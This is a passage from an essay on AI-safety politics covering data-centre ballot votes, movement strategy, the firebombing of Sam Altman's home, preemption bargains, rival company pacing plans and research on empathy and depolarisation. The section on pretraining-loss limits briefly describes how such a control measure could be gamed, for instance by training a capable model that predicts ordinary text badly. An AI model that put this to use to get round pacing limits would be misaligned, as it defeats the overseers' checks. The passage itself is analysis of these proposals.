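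These votes are better evidence for confrontation than the candidates' races, because people could vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. Left populists and Trump voters were on the same side. A hostile campaign can therefore unite people across parties if its target is an industry, which premise 2 does not account for. Such unity may not last once candidates take up the cause. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how Texas Democrats at every level of the ballot ran against data centres, which gave Republicans a reason to defend them.

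The 40 results also overstate national opposition, since measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Few of these voters were trying to prevent a catastrophe. Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US* (2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control.

Whether the bans count as action on AI risk is debatable. A ban in one town may only move a data centre to another. But Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Restrictions on that scale might slow the development of advanced AI or send it abroad, but they would not require developers to test models before release.

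### Whether to build a mass movement

If public pressure works, safety advocates might want to organise it. Leicht argued against this in September 2025, mainly because he thinks the cause is unsuited to a movement. As AI advances, different policies become useful. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand, but its members might see dropping it as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so AI safety campaigners have no agreed way to tell whether a new demand is better than the old one.

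Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Concern about extinction alone will not draw enough people to a march, so organisers would recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality or the environment, and those people would soon set the demands. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that do nothing about the most dangerous systems.

Leicht also worries that organising would discredit the support that already exists. He thinks senators voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws partly because public opposition looked genuine. Five thousand activists impress a politician when they seem to represent many more people who feel the same way, but not when a wealthy donor has recruited them. He would rather fund narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as young people or artists.

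Critics of this view reply that experts have already tried on their own and failed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists what insiders achieved, including President Biden's executive order on AI and parts of the European AI Act, but notes that these gains were fragile. Trump cancelled the order, and Europe delayed much of the Act. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the constituencies that turn up will shape the law. The same article cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. Transformer suggests that safety advocates may therefore need to join forces with people who have other worries. Leicht could take the same poll as a reason to expect such a coalition to drop its demands about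 extinction first.

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, wants a mass movement but shares the fear of polarisation. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, says it welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they accept its proposals, and insists on messages that suit both parties. British campaigners against the slave trade combined public pressure with lobbying, but they needed two decades to end the trade and three more to abolish slavery. That is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

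Another option is for advocates to keep AI out of the news for as long as possible and use the time to pass technical laws. Leicht's proposed bargain over preemption rests on similar reasoning. The record gives this strategy limited support. When few voters cared about AI, California and New York passed safety laws, but Congress did not pass even an uncontroversial bill on a testing institute. Senate leaders negotiated over binding duties for developers only after Jacob Coxon's warning had reached an enormous audience.

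Advocates no longer control the timing of confrontation. A march in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, yet by November communities in 10 states were voting on data centres. The public had become angry without a safety movement to organise it. Leicht was right that this anger would settle on other grievances, but it did so even though safety advocates had mostly stayed out, so staying out does not prevent it. Their remaining choice is whether to join campaigns that are mainly about other issues, in the hope of adding a safety demand.

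### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.

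PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Safety advocates had reacted the same way in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made. Some people outside the field were delighted. Transformer quotes Instagram users, many posting under their full names, who joked about the firebomb or asked how to contribute to bail.

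The attack's effect on the debate is mostly unknown. It did not visibly reduce the demand for caution, since the share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was higher in later polls than in January. But those polls did not measure opinion of safety groups, whose reputation was most at risk. Research on other movements suggests they should worry. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) estimates that violent protests over civil rights moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points in 1968, while non-violent protests had helped the Democrats. Those were large riots, however, and a lone attacker may affect opinion much less.

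Some safety groups already police their own side's language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words. Such discipline keeps moderates distinct from radicals and may prevent some violence. It can do less about someone who has sincerely concluded that AI companies are about to kill everyone, because a calm, courteous argument can also lead to that belief. Transformer proposes giving frightened people something lawful to do, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected.

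## Compromise and coalitions

Compromise is one of the remedies that premise 5 recommends. In *The Spirit of Compromise* (2012), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson define it as an agreement in which each side gives something up to improve on the status quo, and what it gives up depends partly on its opponents' demands. Much of what people call compromise over AI doesn't fit this definition, and different kinds of agreement go wrong in different ways.

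### Kinds of agreement

Opponents who disagree about a single quantity can meet halfway. Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz did this in 2025 when they agreed to cut a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws to five years, though Blackburn later withdrew from the deal. Splitting the difference rewards whoever starts with the more extreme demand. If one side wants rules of strictness 8 and the other wants 2, the midpoint is 5, but it drops to 4 if the second side pretends to want 0, meaning no rules. A compromise can also give one side much less than half of what it wanted. For people worried about catastrophe, a five-year ban would have been almost as bad as a ten-year one if the most dangerous systems arrived in the third year.

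In a trade, each side concedes the issue it cares about less. Trades work best between groups with different priorities, so accelerationists and safety advocates might have more to offer each other than two safety groups that disagree about the size of a fine.

People can also support the same measure for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorised agreement". The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 could accept a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them. Such an agreement is useful when a practical problem is urgent and nobody expects to settle the underlying dispute soon. If nobody has to give anything up, Gutmann and Thompson would not call it a compromise.

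Ethics researchers and safety advocates are obvious candidates for a coalition. They disagree about whether AI could escape human control, but both distrust the companies. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) lists measures that each camp could support for its own reasons: more technical staff in government, better ways to measure what AI systems can do, independent audits, a public system for tracking AI incidents, and clear liability for harm. An ethics researcher wants to know whether a hiring tool discriminates, and a safety advocate whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Neither can find out while companies test their own products and choose which results to publish.

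Several of these ideas later appeared in legislation, such as the incident reports in SB 53 and the licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act, though nobody has shown that the two camps' cooperation was the reason. The camps' unsettled disagreements about theory also tend to return when someone has to write the details. An audit law has to specify what auditors look for, and if there is money for only one kind of test, the camps will compete over which one to fund. Leicht sees a related problem in wider coalitions. Child-safety groups and unions readily opposed a ban on state AI laws because it threatened the laws each group favoured, but it will be much harder to get them to support a particular rule for the most advanced models.

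### When to refuse

The philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), defends many unattractive deals made for the sake of peace but rules out "rotten" ones, which establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. His examples include the bargain over slavery in the American constitution.

Few AI bills come close to this. A weak disclosure law may leave people in danger, but it doesn't subject them to cruelty. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone might reply that no law should permit companies to build it. That may be a good reason to vote against a bill, but it is a judgement about risk. Whether it is a good reason depends on whether the alternative is a ban or no law at all.

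A more common moral problem is that the negotiators trade away something that belongs to other people. If safety advocates accept the loss of state laws on discrimination or children's chatbots in return for rules about catastrophic risk, most of the harm falls on people who took no part in the negotiations.

Even a fair deal needs people who are willing to make it, and Gutmann and Thompson blame the "permanent campaign" for a shortage of such people. Candidates win elections by standing firm on principle and persuading voters to distrust the other side. Legislators who want to pass a law have to bend their principles a little and assume that their opponents might be sincere. Politicians who never stop campaigning lose these legislative habits. AI groups quickly picked up the habits of campaigning in 2026, when their super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars. An organisation that tells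 donors in the spring that preemption is a gift to Big Tech cannot easily accept some preemption in the autumn, even on good terms.

### Preemption in exchange for safety rules

The best-developed proposal for a trade would give accelerationists broad preemption of state AI laws and safety advocates federal rules for the most advanced models. Dean Ball, who had complained in 2025 that AI policy was becoming negatively polarised, published a version that autumn. According to Leicht, one of its main contributions was to write California's SB 53 into federal law. Ball had few objections to SB 53, so this would have been a small concession for him to make to avoid dozens of conflicting state laws.

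Leicht supported the idea but thought Ball was offering too little. California had already enacted SB 53, and the risk of Congress preempting it did not seem high, so a federal copy would not persuade safety advocates to endanger their alliances. He wanted at least light testing of models before release, or a few duties that applied to a developer as a whole. In return, safety advocates would keep their rules narrow and let preemption cover more subjects than those rules did.

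His case rests on what happens to AI safety advocates who stay in a broad coalition instead. Suppose they get a clause about frontier models added to a popular child-safety bill. Late in the process, the industry offers to drop its opposition if the clause is removed. The child-safety groups have no strong reason to risk their bill for the clause, so they agree. Super PACs make this worse because, although they can't defeat a popular bill, they can threaten legislators over a clause that few voters have heard of. Child-safety groups might then stop inviting AI safety advocates to meetings, to avoid attracting the lobbyists.

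Safety advocates have since fared better than he expected. He doubted that their donors could offset the accelerationists' money, but safety advocates and left populists together outspent the accelerationists in the midterms. He saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a popular concern, but Jacob Coxon's warning then reached an enormous audience. He also expected the opportunity for frontier legislation to shrink after the election, but the preemption clauses on offer have become narrower and the proposed safety rules stricter. But none of this has produced a federal law, so he may still be right that people who wait for a better deal will get no deal at all.

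Critics object that safety advocates would lose their allies by negotiating. Leicht answers that the advocates could negotiate in private and commit only when a deal was close. Groups with the most to lose could voice mild reservations in public while quietly telling congressional offices that they would not fight the bill. This might work, but allies who discovered it would have more reason to distrust the groups than if they had bargained openly.

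By late 2026, prominent supporters of safety rules were refusing to accept broad preemption of state laws in exchange for a federal bill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a federal bill should mainly be a floor for safety regulation and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and would accept only the narrowest preemption of frontier safety laws. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had judged a leaked draft bill by Anthropic not clearly better than no law, because it would have preempted so much.

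Yet Mowshowitz sees room for preemption on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety, the subjects other members of the coalition care about most. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot would probably give up the frontier rules instead.

### Why a friendly negotiator might refuse

Suppose safety advocates value a federal safety law at 6. Preemption reduces that value by 4 and damaged alliances reduce it by 1, so the deal is worth 1. They also see a 50% chance of getting a deal worth 8 in a later Congress, but they multiply its value by 0.6 because models released in the meantime would escape the rules. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 8 × 0.6 = 2.4, so they refuse the current deal even though they don't dislike the other side.

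The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the disagreement depends on.

| Assumption | Deal now | Waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 1 | 2.4 | Wait |
| Dangerous AI may come soon, so delay multiplies the later deal's value by 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | Accept |
| The chance of a later deal is only 20% | 1 | 0.96 | Accept |
| Narrower preemption costs 2 instead of 4 | 3 | 2.4 | Accept |

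Two safety advocates with the same values can disagree about the trade because one expects dangerous AI by 2028 and the other by 2045. Someone who wants to change the second advocate's mind could offer narrower preemption or evidence that time is short. Courtesy would help only if it changed one of the advocate's estimates, for example by making the other side's promise more believable.

The calculation also assumes that an agreed deal becomes law. The best argument for Leicht's secrecy is that open negotiations damage alliances even if the deal doesn't pass. If that damage is 1 and Congress passes the deal half the time, the expected value of negotiating openly is 0.5 × (6 − 4) − 1 = 0.

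Safety advocates also face the risk that a later Congress will repeal the law's safety rules but keep its preemption, leaving advocates worse off than before the law passed. A clause that made the two expire together would reduce this risk.

### The Curve

Members of rival camps sometimes discuss such a deal. The Curve is a three-day conference in Berkeley that brings together safety advocates, accelerationists, AI company researchers and policy writers. Leicht reports in *A Coalition For The Future* that many private conversations at the autumn 2025 meeting were about a "grand bargain" over preemption. Most of the people he spoke to would have enacted it if they could. But they doubted that the other side would keep its word, remembered the fight over SB 1047, and wondered whether they could get more by outmanoeuvring their opponents.

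In the following weeks, critics of the safety movement saw a public call to prohibit superintelligence as proof of their fears, and the attacks on Anthropic made others doubt that accelerationists wanted a compromise. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, published a thoughtful account of his disagreements with safety advocates, and many of them replied just as thoughtfully. He asked for more discussion between people who expect very fast AI progress and sceptics such as the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. The conference had just held a three-hour session like this.

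The friendliness at The Curve is weak evidence about what a deal could achieve in Congress. Attendees chose to spend three days with their opponents, and Leicht says they share an understanding of the technology and a wish to see its potential realised. He wants them to unite partly against politicians who exploit public anxiety about AI. Unions and right-wing populists could reasonably see that as a pact between insiders against everyone else, and union leaders called the Great American AI Act a giveaway to the industry.

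### Which worries move people

A wider coalition would have to include people who worry about AI for other reasons. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which reasons Americans find most persuasive. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 people a selection from 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

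Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, whose appeal varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

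Making people choose between messages is a good way to rank them, because respondents can't call everything important. But it doesn't show whether even the top-ranked message would get anyone to act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation, so messages about extinction may be more persuasive now.

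Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns about everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a politician can satisfy a voter worried about jobs with a retraining programme, which does nothing about loss of control. A better experiment would give people different messages and measure their support for a specific bill on frontier models. If the jobs message raised support more than the extinction message did, safety advocates would have a much stronger reason to use it.

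Some ethics researchers worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout the experiments, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

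So members of the public can apparently worry about both. The result is weaker evidence about regulators and funders, and the ethics researchers were mostly complaining about where those groups direct their attention. A legislator has room for one AI bill and a foundation has a fixed budget, so they may have to choose even if voters don't.

### Whether to take up other causes

*AI safety can't afford a second cause* argues for seeking allies in both parties. It separates "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing and treaties, which AI safety can't do without, from "hobby politics", such as an advocate's views on immigration or housing. Under its proposal, safety organisations would endorse nobody, except perhaps on AI grounds, and the more public someone's role, the less they would say about issues other than AI.

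One respondent to the essay thought safety advocates had already lost a great deal by avoiding the left. In this view, people with left-wing instincts about commercial motives would have opposed the AI companies from outside, but safety-minded people joined the companies and helped them race. The essay's writer answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, which makes the left an awkward ally for people who think AI works alarmingly well. The writer named Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis among the Republicans worth courting. Another respondent pointed out that many advocates see these causes as the same problem, a general failure to coordinate, so they wouldn't accept that the other causes are hobbies.

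A third discussion concerned Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about many subjects, from climate change to terminology. One reader said the range of his posts had never made them doubt that he took climate change seriously. The essay's writer replied that each extra opinion still drives away some people who might have agreed about the main cause.

Nobody in the exchange measured that harm. In at least one real case, critics who attacked the testing group METR in September 2026 complained that its chief executive had argued for open borders, but they were looking for reasons to attack METR and would probably have found another. An experiment could show people the same AI warning from someone whose other posts were about AI, immigration or gardening, and compare how much Republicans and Democrats believed it. If posts about gardening reduced belief in the warning as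 much as posts about immigration, the problem would be a lack of focus, as in the essay's comparison with an astronomer who tweets about zoning. If only the immigration posts reduced it, the problem would be partisanship, and advocates could safely post about their hobbies.

A group can keep quiet about other causes and still be part of a broad coalition. For example, a safety group can support an audit bill alongside a union without taking a position on the minimum wage.

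A group finds it harder to stay honest when it adopts other people's worries about AI because those worries poll well. Opponents already accuse safety advocates of having a hidden agenda, and advocates who talk about children while privately caring only about extinction invite that accusation. A group can check its sincerity by asking whether it would still support a child-safety measure that did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Many advocates could honestly say yes, and the results of Hoes and Gilardi suggest that they can mention both dangers.

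### The companies' rival plans for slowing down

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow down, but each company had its own idea of how. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work could no longer keep up with how fast models were improving. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together control the pace of development, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

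*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk reacted favourably. Karpf himself doubted that the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Altman also took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure usually means a more capable model. Companies would promise not to go below a certain loss until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures, which companies normally keep secret.

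The proposal faced a technical objection with commercial consequences. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides each word into many more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict words equally well, with an average loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other 1.5, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. A minimum loss of 0.9 per token would stop only the second model's developer. Measuring loss per character would remove this particular unfairness.

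Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on how low a model's pre-training loss can go would be good, but less so than other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit.

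On 26 November, about three months after leaving Anthropic, Shaya Zarkesh published an open letter on why such proposals might never lead to an agreement. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic justifies building advanced AI by saying that its competitors can't be trusted to lead. Thinking better of OpenAI would weaken that justification, so Anthropic's staff have a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Any way of slowing down will suit some companies better than others, and there will be reasonable arguments against all of them. Anthropic might therefore reject a workable plan without being able to tell whether it did so for safety or out of self-interest. Zarkesh calls the publication of OpenAI's loss figures an "olive branch", but accepts that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that favours it.

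This is one former employee's interpretation of colleagues' motives, and it would be hard to test. But it explains how negotiations can fail even when the people involved are altruistic, share a goal and don't abuse each other in public.

Four days later, both companies published new plans. In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. A company could obey the speed limit, the capability limits or the limit on loss while breaking the others.

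Anthropic also acted alone, without needing anyone else's consent. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The delay counts as action on AI risk because the company gives something up. But if competitors keep going, Anthropic gives up more with each further delay, so the companies still need a common rule.

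On 4 December, Anthropic responded to OpenAI in kind. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, called Pachocki's article valuable and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan also warned that loss does not measure what models learn in the second stage of training, such as writing code and solving science problems, and then set out Anthropic's own proposal.

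## Empathy towards opponents

Premise 5 recommends empathy as well as compromise. Empathy here may mean understanding opponents, feeling for them or treating them with respect. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, could exchange proposals for slowing down without liking each other, but each needed to know what the other wanted. The evidence differs for each kind of empathy.

### Three kinds of empathy

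Perspective-taking means working out what another person thinks and why. Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020), in *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization*, describe empathic concern as a tendency to feel sympathy or compassion for a person in distress. They distinguish it from becoming distressed oneself, which makes people want to get away. Respect is a way of behaving. A respectful listener asks for someone's opinion, hears the answer out and doesn't pass judgement on it, whatever they privately think.

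A person can understand opponents without feeling concern for them, as when a lobbyist uses that understanding to defeat them. A campaigner can also feel deeply for people who lose their jobs without knowing what they want. In the American survey by Simas and colleagues, people with more empathic concern usually scored higher on perspective-taking too, but there were many exceptions. The correlation was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

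People debating AI risk mainly need to understand their opponents. They also need to respect them, because people rarely give their real reasons to someone who seems to despise them. How much compassion matters depends on who is talking.

Suppose a safety researcher meets an ethics researcher at a conference and asks why she dismisses the danger of extinction. She may feel interrogated, as ethics researchers did when safety advocates asked them this. He could instead ask what she expects AI to be able to do in ten years, and he might learn from her answer why she distrusts warnings about extinction. He might also feel sorry for her colleagues who lost their jobs after raising concerns about AI. But neither of them would learn from his sympathy whether AI could escape human control, or what an audit law should require.

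Some AI company employees, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, have said publicly that the danger from AI is serious, but a safety advocate who meets an employee may assume that they haven't grasped it. If the employee carries on working because they fear competitors will overtake the company, the reason Jacob Coxon gave, the advocate would learn more by asking what kind of agreement would let the company slow down. Compassion, however, could make an advocate with close friends at a company hesitate to support a law that would hurt it.

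Compassion matters more when a campaigner knocks on the door of a translator who fears losing her work to AI. She is in distress and will notice if the campaigner doesn't care. But the campaigner also has to find out what she wants. Like many people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, she may not expect politics to help. Respecting her would include telling her honestly whether the campaign's bill would protect her job or only reduce the risk of catastrophe.

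### Persuasion on the doorstep

The best evidence that a respectful conversation can change opinions comes from deep canvassing. A canvasser asks a voter for their view on a policy and doesn't criticise the answer, even if it is hostile. The two then swap stories about their lives. In a conversation about immigration, for example, the canvasser might ask about a time when someone showed the voter compassion. The canvasser lets the voter draw a lesson from the stories, then makes some arguments and asks whether the voter's view has changed.

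In 2015 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the method in Miami, where 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*. They randomly assigned voters to a roughly ten-minute conversation about transgender people or to one about recycling. The first group became about 10 degrees warmer towards transgender people on the feeling thermometer, and the effect lasted at least three months. It also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, although this appeared only after the survey defined "transgender". The result mattered partly because the journal Science had retracted an earlier canvassing study that May, after critics questioned whether its data were genuine.

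*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes three further experiments with 6,869 voters. In the first, canvassers reached 2,374 people in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterms. Some had the full conversation about unauthorised immigrants, some heard the same arguments without the exchange of stories, and some had a brief chat about another subject.

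The full conversation reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The effect lasted at least four months, during which Donald Trump was campaigning against immigration. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The full conversation was also longer (11 minutes compared with 5), but longer conversations did not work better in the second experiment.

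The other two experiments, about transgender people, found effects that lasted at least a month. Face-to-face conversations had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, even when the only story came from a video on the canvasser's phone. Telephone calls had an effect of 0.04. Both effects were smaller than the 0.16 found in Miami, perhaps because the later canvassing groups had less experience.

The full conversations combined stories with careful listening, so these experiments could not show whether the listening helped. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues tested the two separately in *Listen for a change*. The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025) reports that 1,485 Americans each had a ten-minute video conversation about unauthorised immigration with a trained canvasser. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether the canvasser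 listened well. Good listening made people more trusting and less defensive, but it did not clearly make them easier to persuade.

Most of the persuasion may therefore come from stories. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) found support in particular for stories about the experiences of someone from the other group. Such stories suit some AI risks better than others. A campaigner can tell voters about someone who was wrongly refused a loan by an automated system, but nobody has yet experienced a loss of control over AI.

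### Warmer feelings across party lines

Other experiments try to make people like their opponents. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired 478 Americans with a stranger from the other party for a video call of about 12 minutes. Everyone discussed their idea of a perfect day, but only some knew that their partner supported the other party. Those who knew became 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters than those who didn't. They were also more likely to think that the other party's voters respected people like them.

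In a second experiment with 338 people, the perfect-day conversation again made people warmer towards opponents. But people who discussed what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other did not become significantly warmer. Conversations about a disputed AI bill might resemble these party discussions, though the researchers chose party loyalty as a topic because opponents often agree about particular policies.

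The largest comparison of methods is by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They collected 252 ideas from academics and campaigners, chose 25 and tested them online on 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three of the treatments reduced hostility towards the other party, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants given 50 cents to divide with a supporter of the other party gave away 17.6 cents without treatment and about 2 cents more with it.

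The most effective treatment was a video of British people who disagreed about politics but got on well, which reduced hostility by 10.5 points. Explaining why opponents hold their views did much less. Reading about the personal suffering behind an opponent's views reduced hostility by only 2 points. Understanding opponents may still help people bargain with them, but introducing people to likeable opponents is a better way to create warmer feelings.

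### Feeling for one's own side

Compassion can also make people more partisan. Someone who feels strongly for a teenager harmed by a chatbot may hate the company that made it and everyone who defends that company. Simas and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2016 and found that people with more empathic concern disliked the other party more. Those with the highest scores were 27 percentage points more likely than those with the lowest to give the other party the worst possible rating. But people with more empathic concern were also less bothered by having an opponent as a neighbour or in-law.

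Simas and colleagues then asked 1,232 students in Houston to read about a protest that shut down a speech, where a protester hit a student who was trying to listen. The researchers randomly varied which party the speaker had criticised. Students with high empathic concern were keener to silence a speaker who attacked their own party. They were also more likely to find the injury at least slightly funny when the victim had come to hear such a speaker (68% compared with 54%).

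In *Screw Those Guys*, Allamong and Peterson (2020) asked people about someone who might lose their health insurance. More empathic Democrats felt warmer towards that person, but more empathic Republicans felt colder, and the difference grew when the person supported the other party. Levine, in *Empathy boosts polarization*, suggests that empathy may fix people's attention on suffering and discourage them from hearing other views. That would make it harder for them to find out whether an opponent is wrong, because they have to consider the opponent's reasons to do so.

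The reply is that this objection applies more to compassion than to understanding. *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization* (Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher, 2024) repeated the research in the Netherlands. Among 1,258 voters, those with more empathic concern were more polarised, while those who more often took other people's perspectives were less polarised. In an experiment with 438 students, the best perspective-takers were no keener to silence a speaker from the other side than one from their own.

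The reply is only moderately strong, because Simas and colleagues found no reliable benefit from perspective-taking in the United States. Both teams also measured how empathic people already were without trying to change it, so teaching people to take an opponent's perspective might not have the same effect as a lifelong habit of doing so.

### Whether warmth changes anything else

Voters can like their opponents more without changing how they vote. Santoro and Broockman tested nine attitudes, including support for bipartisan laws and for the other party's policies, and found no reliable effect on any of them, even straight after the perfect-day conversation. In the test by Voelkel and colleagues, three of the treatments that reduced hostility also increased support for undemocratic practices.

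Some methods do change views on policy. Deep canvassing did, although it aimed to change opinions about a particular group and its rights, not to make Democrats and Republicans like each other. Six of the 25 treatments also made people less opposed to cooperation between the parties in Congress. But that opposition already averaged only 21 on a 100-point scale, so unwilling voters were probably not the main obstacle to cooperation.

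Goodwill between legislators might matter more. In the earlier model of a vote, the pivot wanted rules of strictness 1 and lost 1.5 by giving the other party a win, so no law could pass. If friendship cut that loss to 0.5, a law of strictness just under 1.5 could pass. However, much of the loss comes from the risk that voters and party leaders will punish the pivot, which friendship between legislators would not reduce.

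Understanding opponents can help negotiators even if nobody changes their mind. Simas and colleagues cite research in which perspective-taking, but not compassion, helped negotiators find agreements that neither side had noticed. An accelerationist who mainly objects to obeying dozens of different state laws might accept a federal testing rule, but a safety advocate first has to learn that this is the main objection.

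The effects on feelings also fade quickly. The 9-degree gain in warmth from the perfect-day conversation was gone three months later. When Voelkel and colleagues retested ten of their successful treatments after about two weeks, roughly a third of the original effect remained. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, combined 77 treatments from 25 studies and found an average effect of 5.4 points, which faded within two weeks. Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, quotes their conclusion that such treatments are not, by themselves, "a scalable solution".

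Some effects last longer. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment in which affective polarisation was still lower three months after a conversation with someone from the other party. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, Holliday and colleagues still consider genuine dialogue the most effective single tool, although it is hard to provide on a large scale. Fading is a serious problem for anyone trying to reduce polarisation across a whole country with one video. It may matter less for a few dozen negotiators who meet every week and can renew their goodwill, but these experiments did not test that.

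### Who has to do the listening

Empathy towards opponents is a greater burden for some people than for others. An AI company can pay staff to study its critics. The translator would have to do it in her own time, after losing half her clients, and she has already heard the company's side in its advertising. Asking her to understand the executives who sell her replacement means asking the injured person to make the dispute more comfortable for everyone else. Ethics researchers who lost their jobs could object for the same reason. Powerful people can also call for empathy to shift attention from what they did to how rudely their critics describe it.

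This demand is especially hard to meet in deep canvassing. Canvassers must not object when voters say hostile things, and transgender canvassers conducted 37% of the conversations in the second experiment.

People outside the affected group can do much of this work. In the immigration experiment, canvassers who were not immigrants changed voters' views by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for immigrant canvassers. The more powerful side can also listen first. An AI executive could spend a day hearing from translators without asking for anything in return, and the translators could keep campaigning against the company.

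This answers only part of the objection. The canvassing experiments tested whether ordinary voters could be made kinder to a vulnerable group, not whether powerful people treat weaker critics any better after listening to them.

### What follows for premise 5

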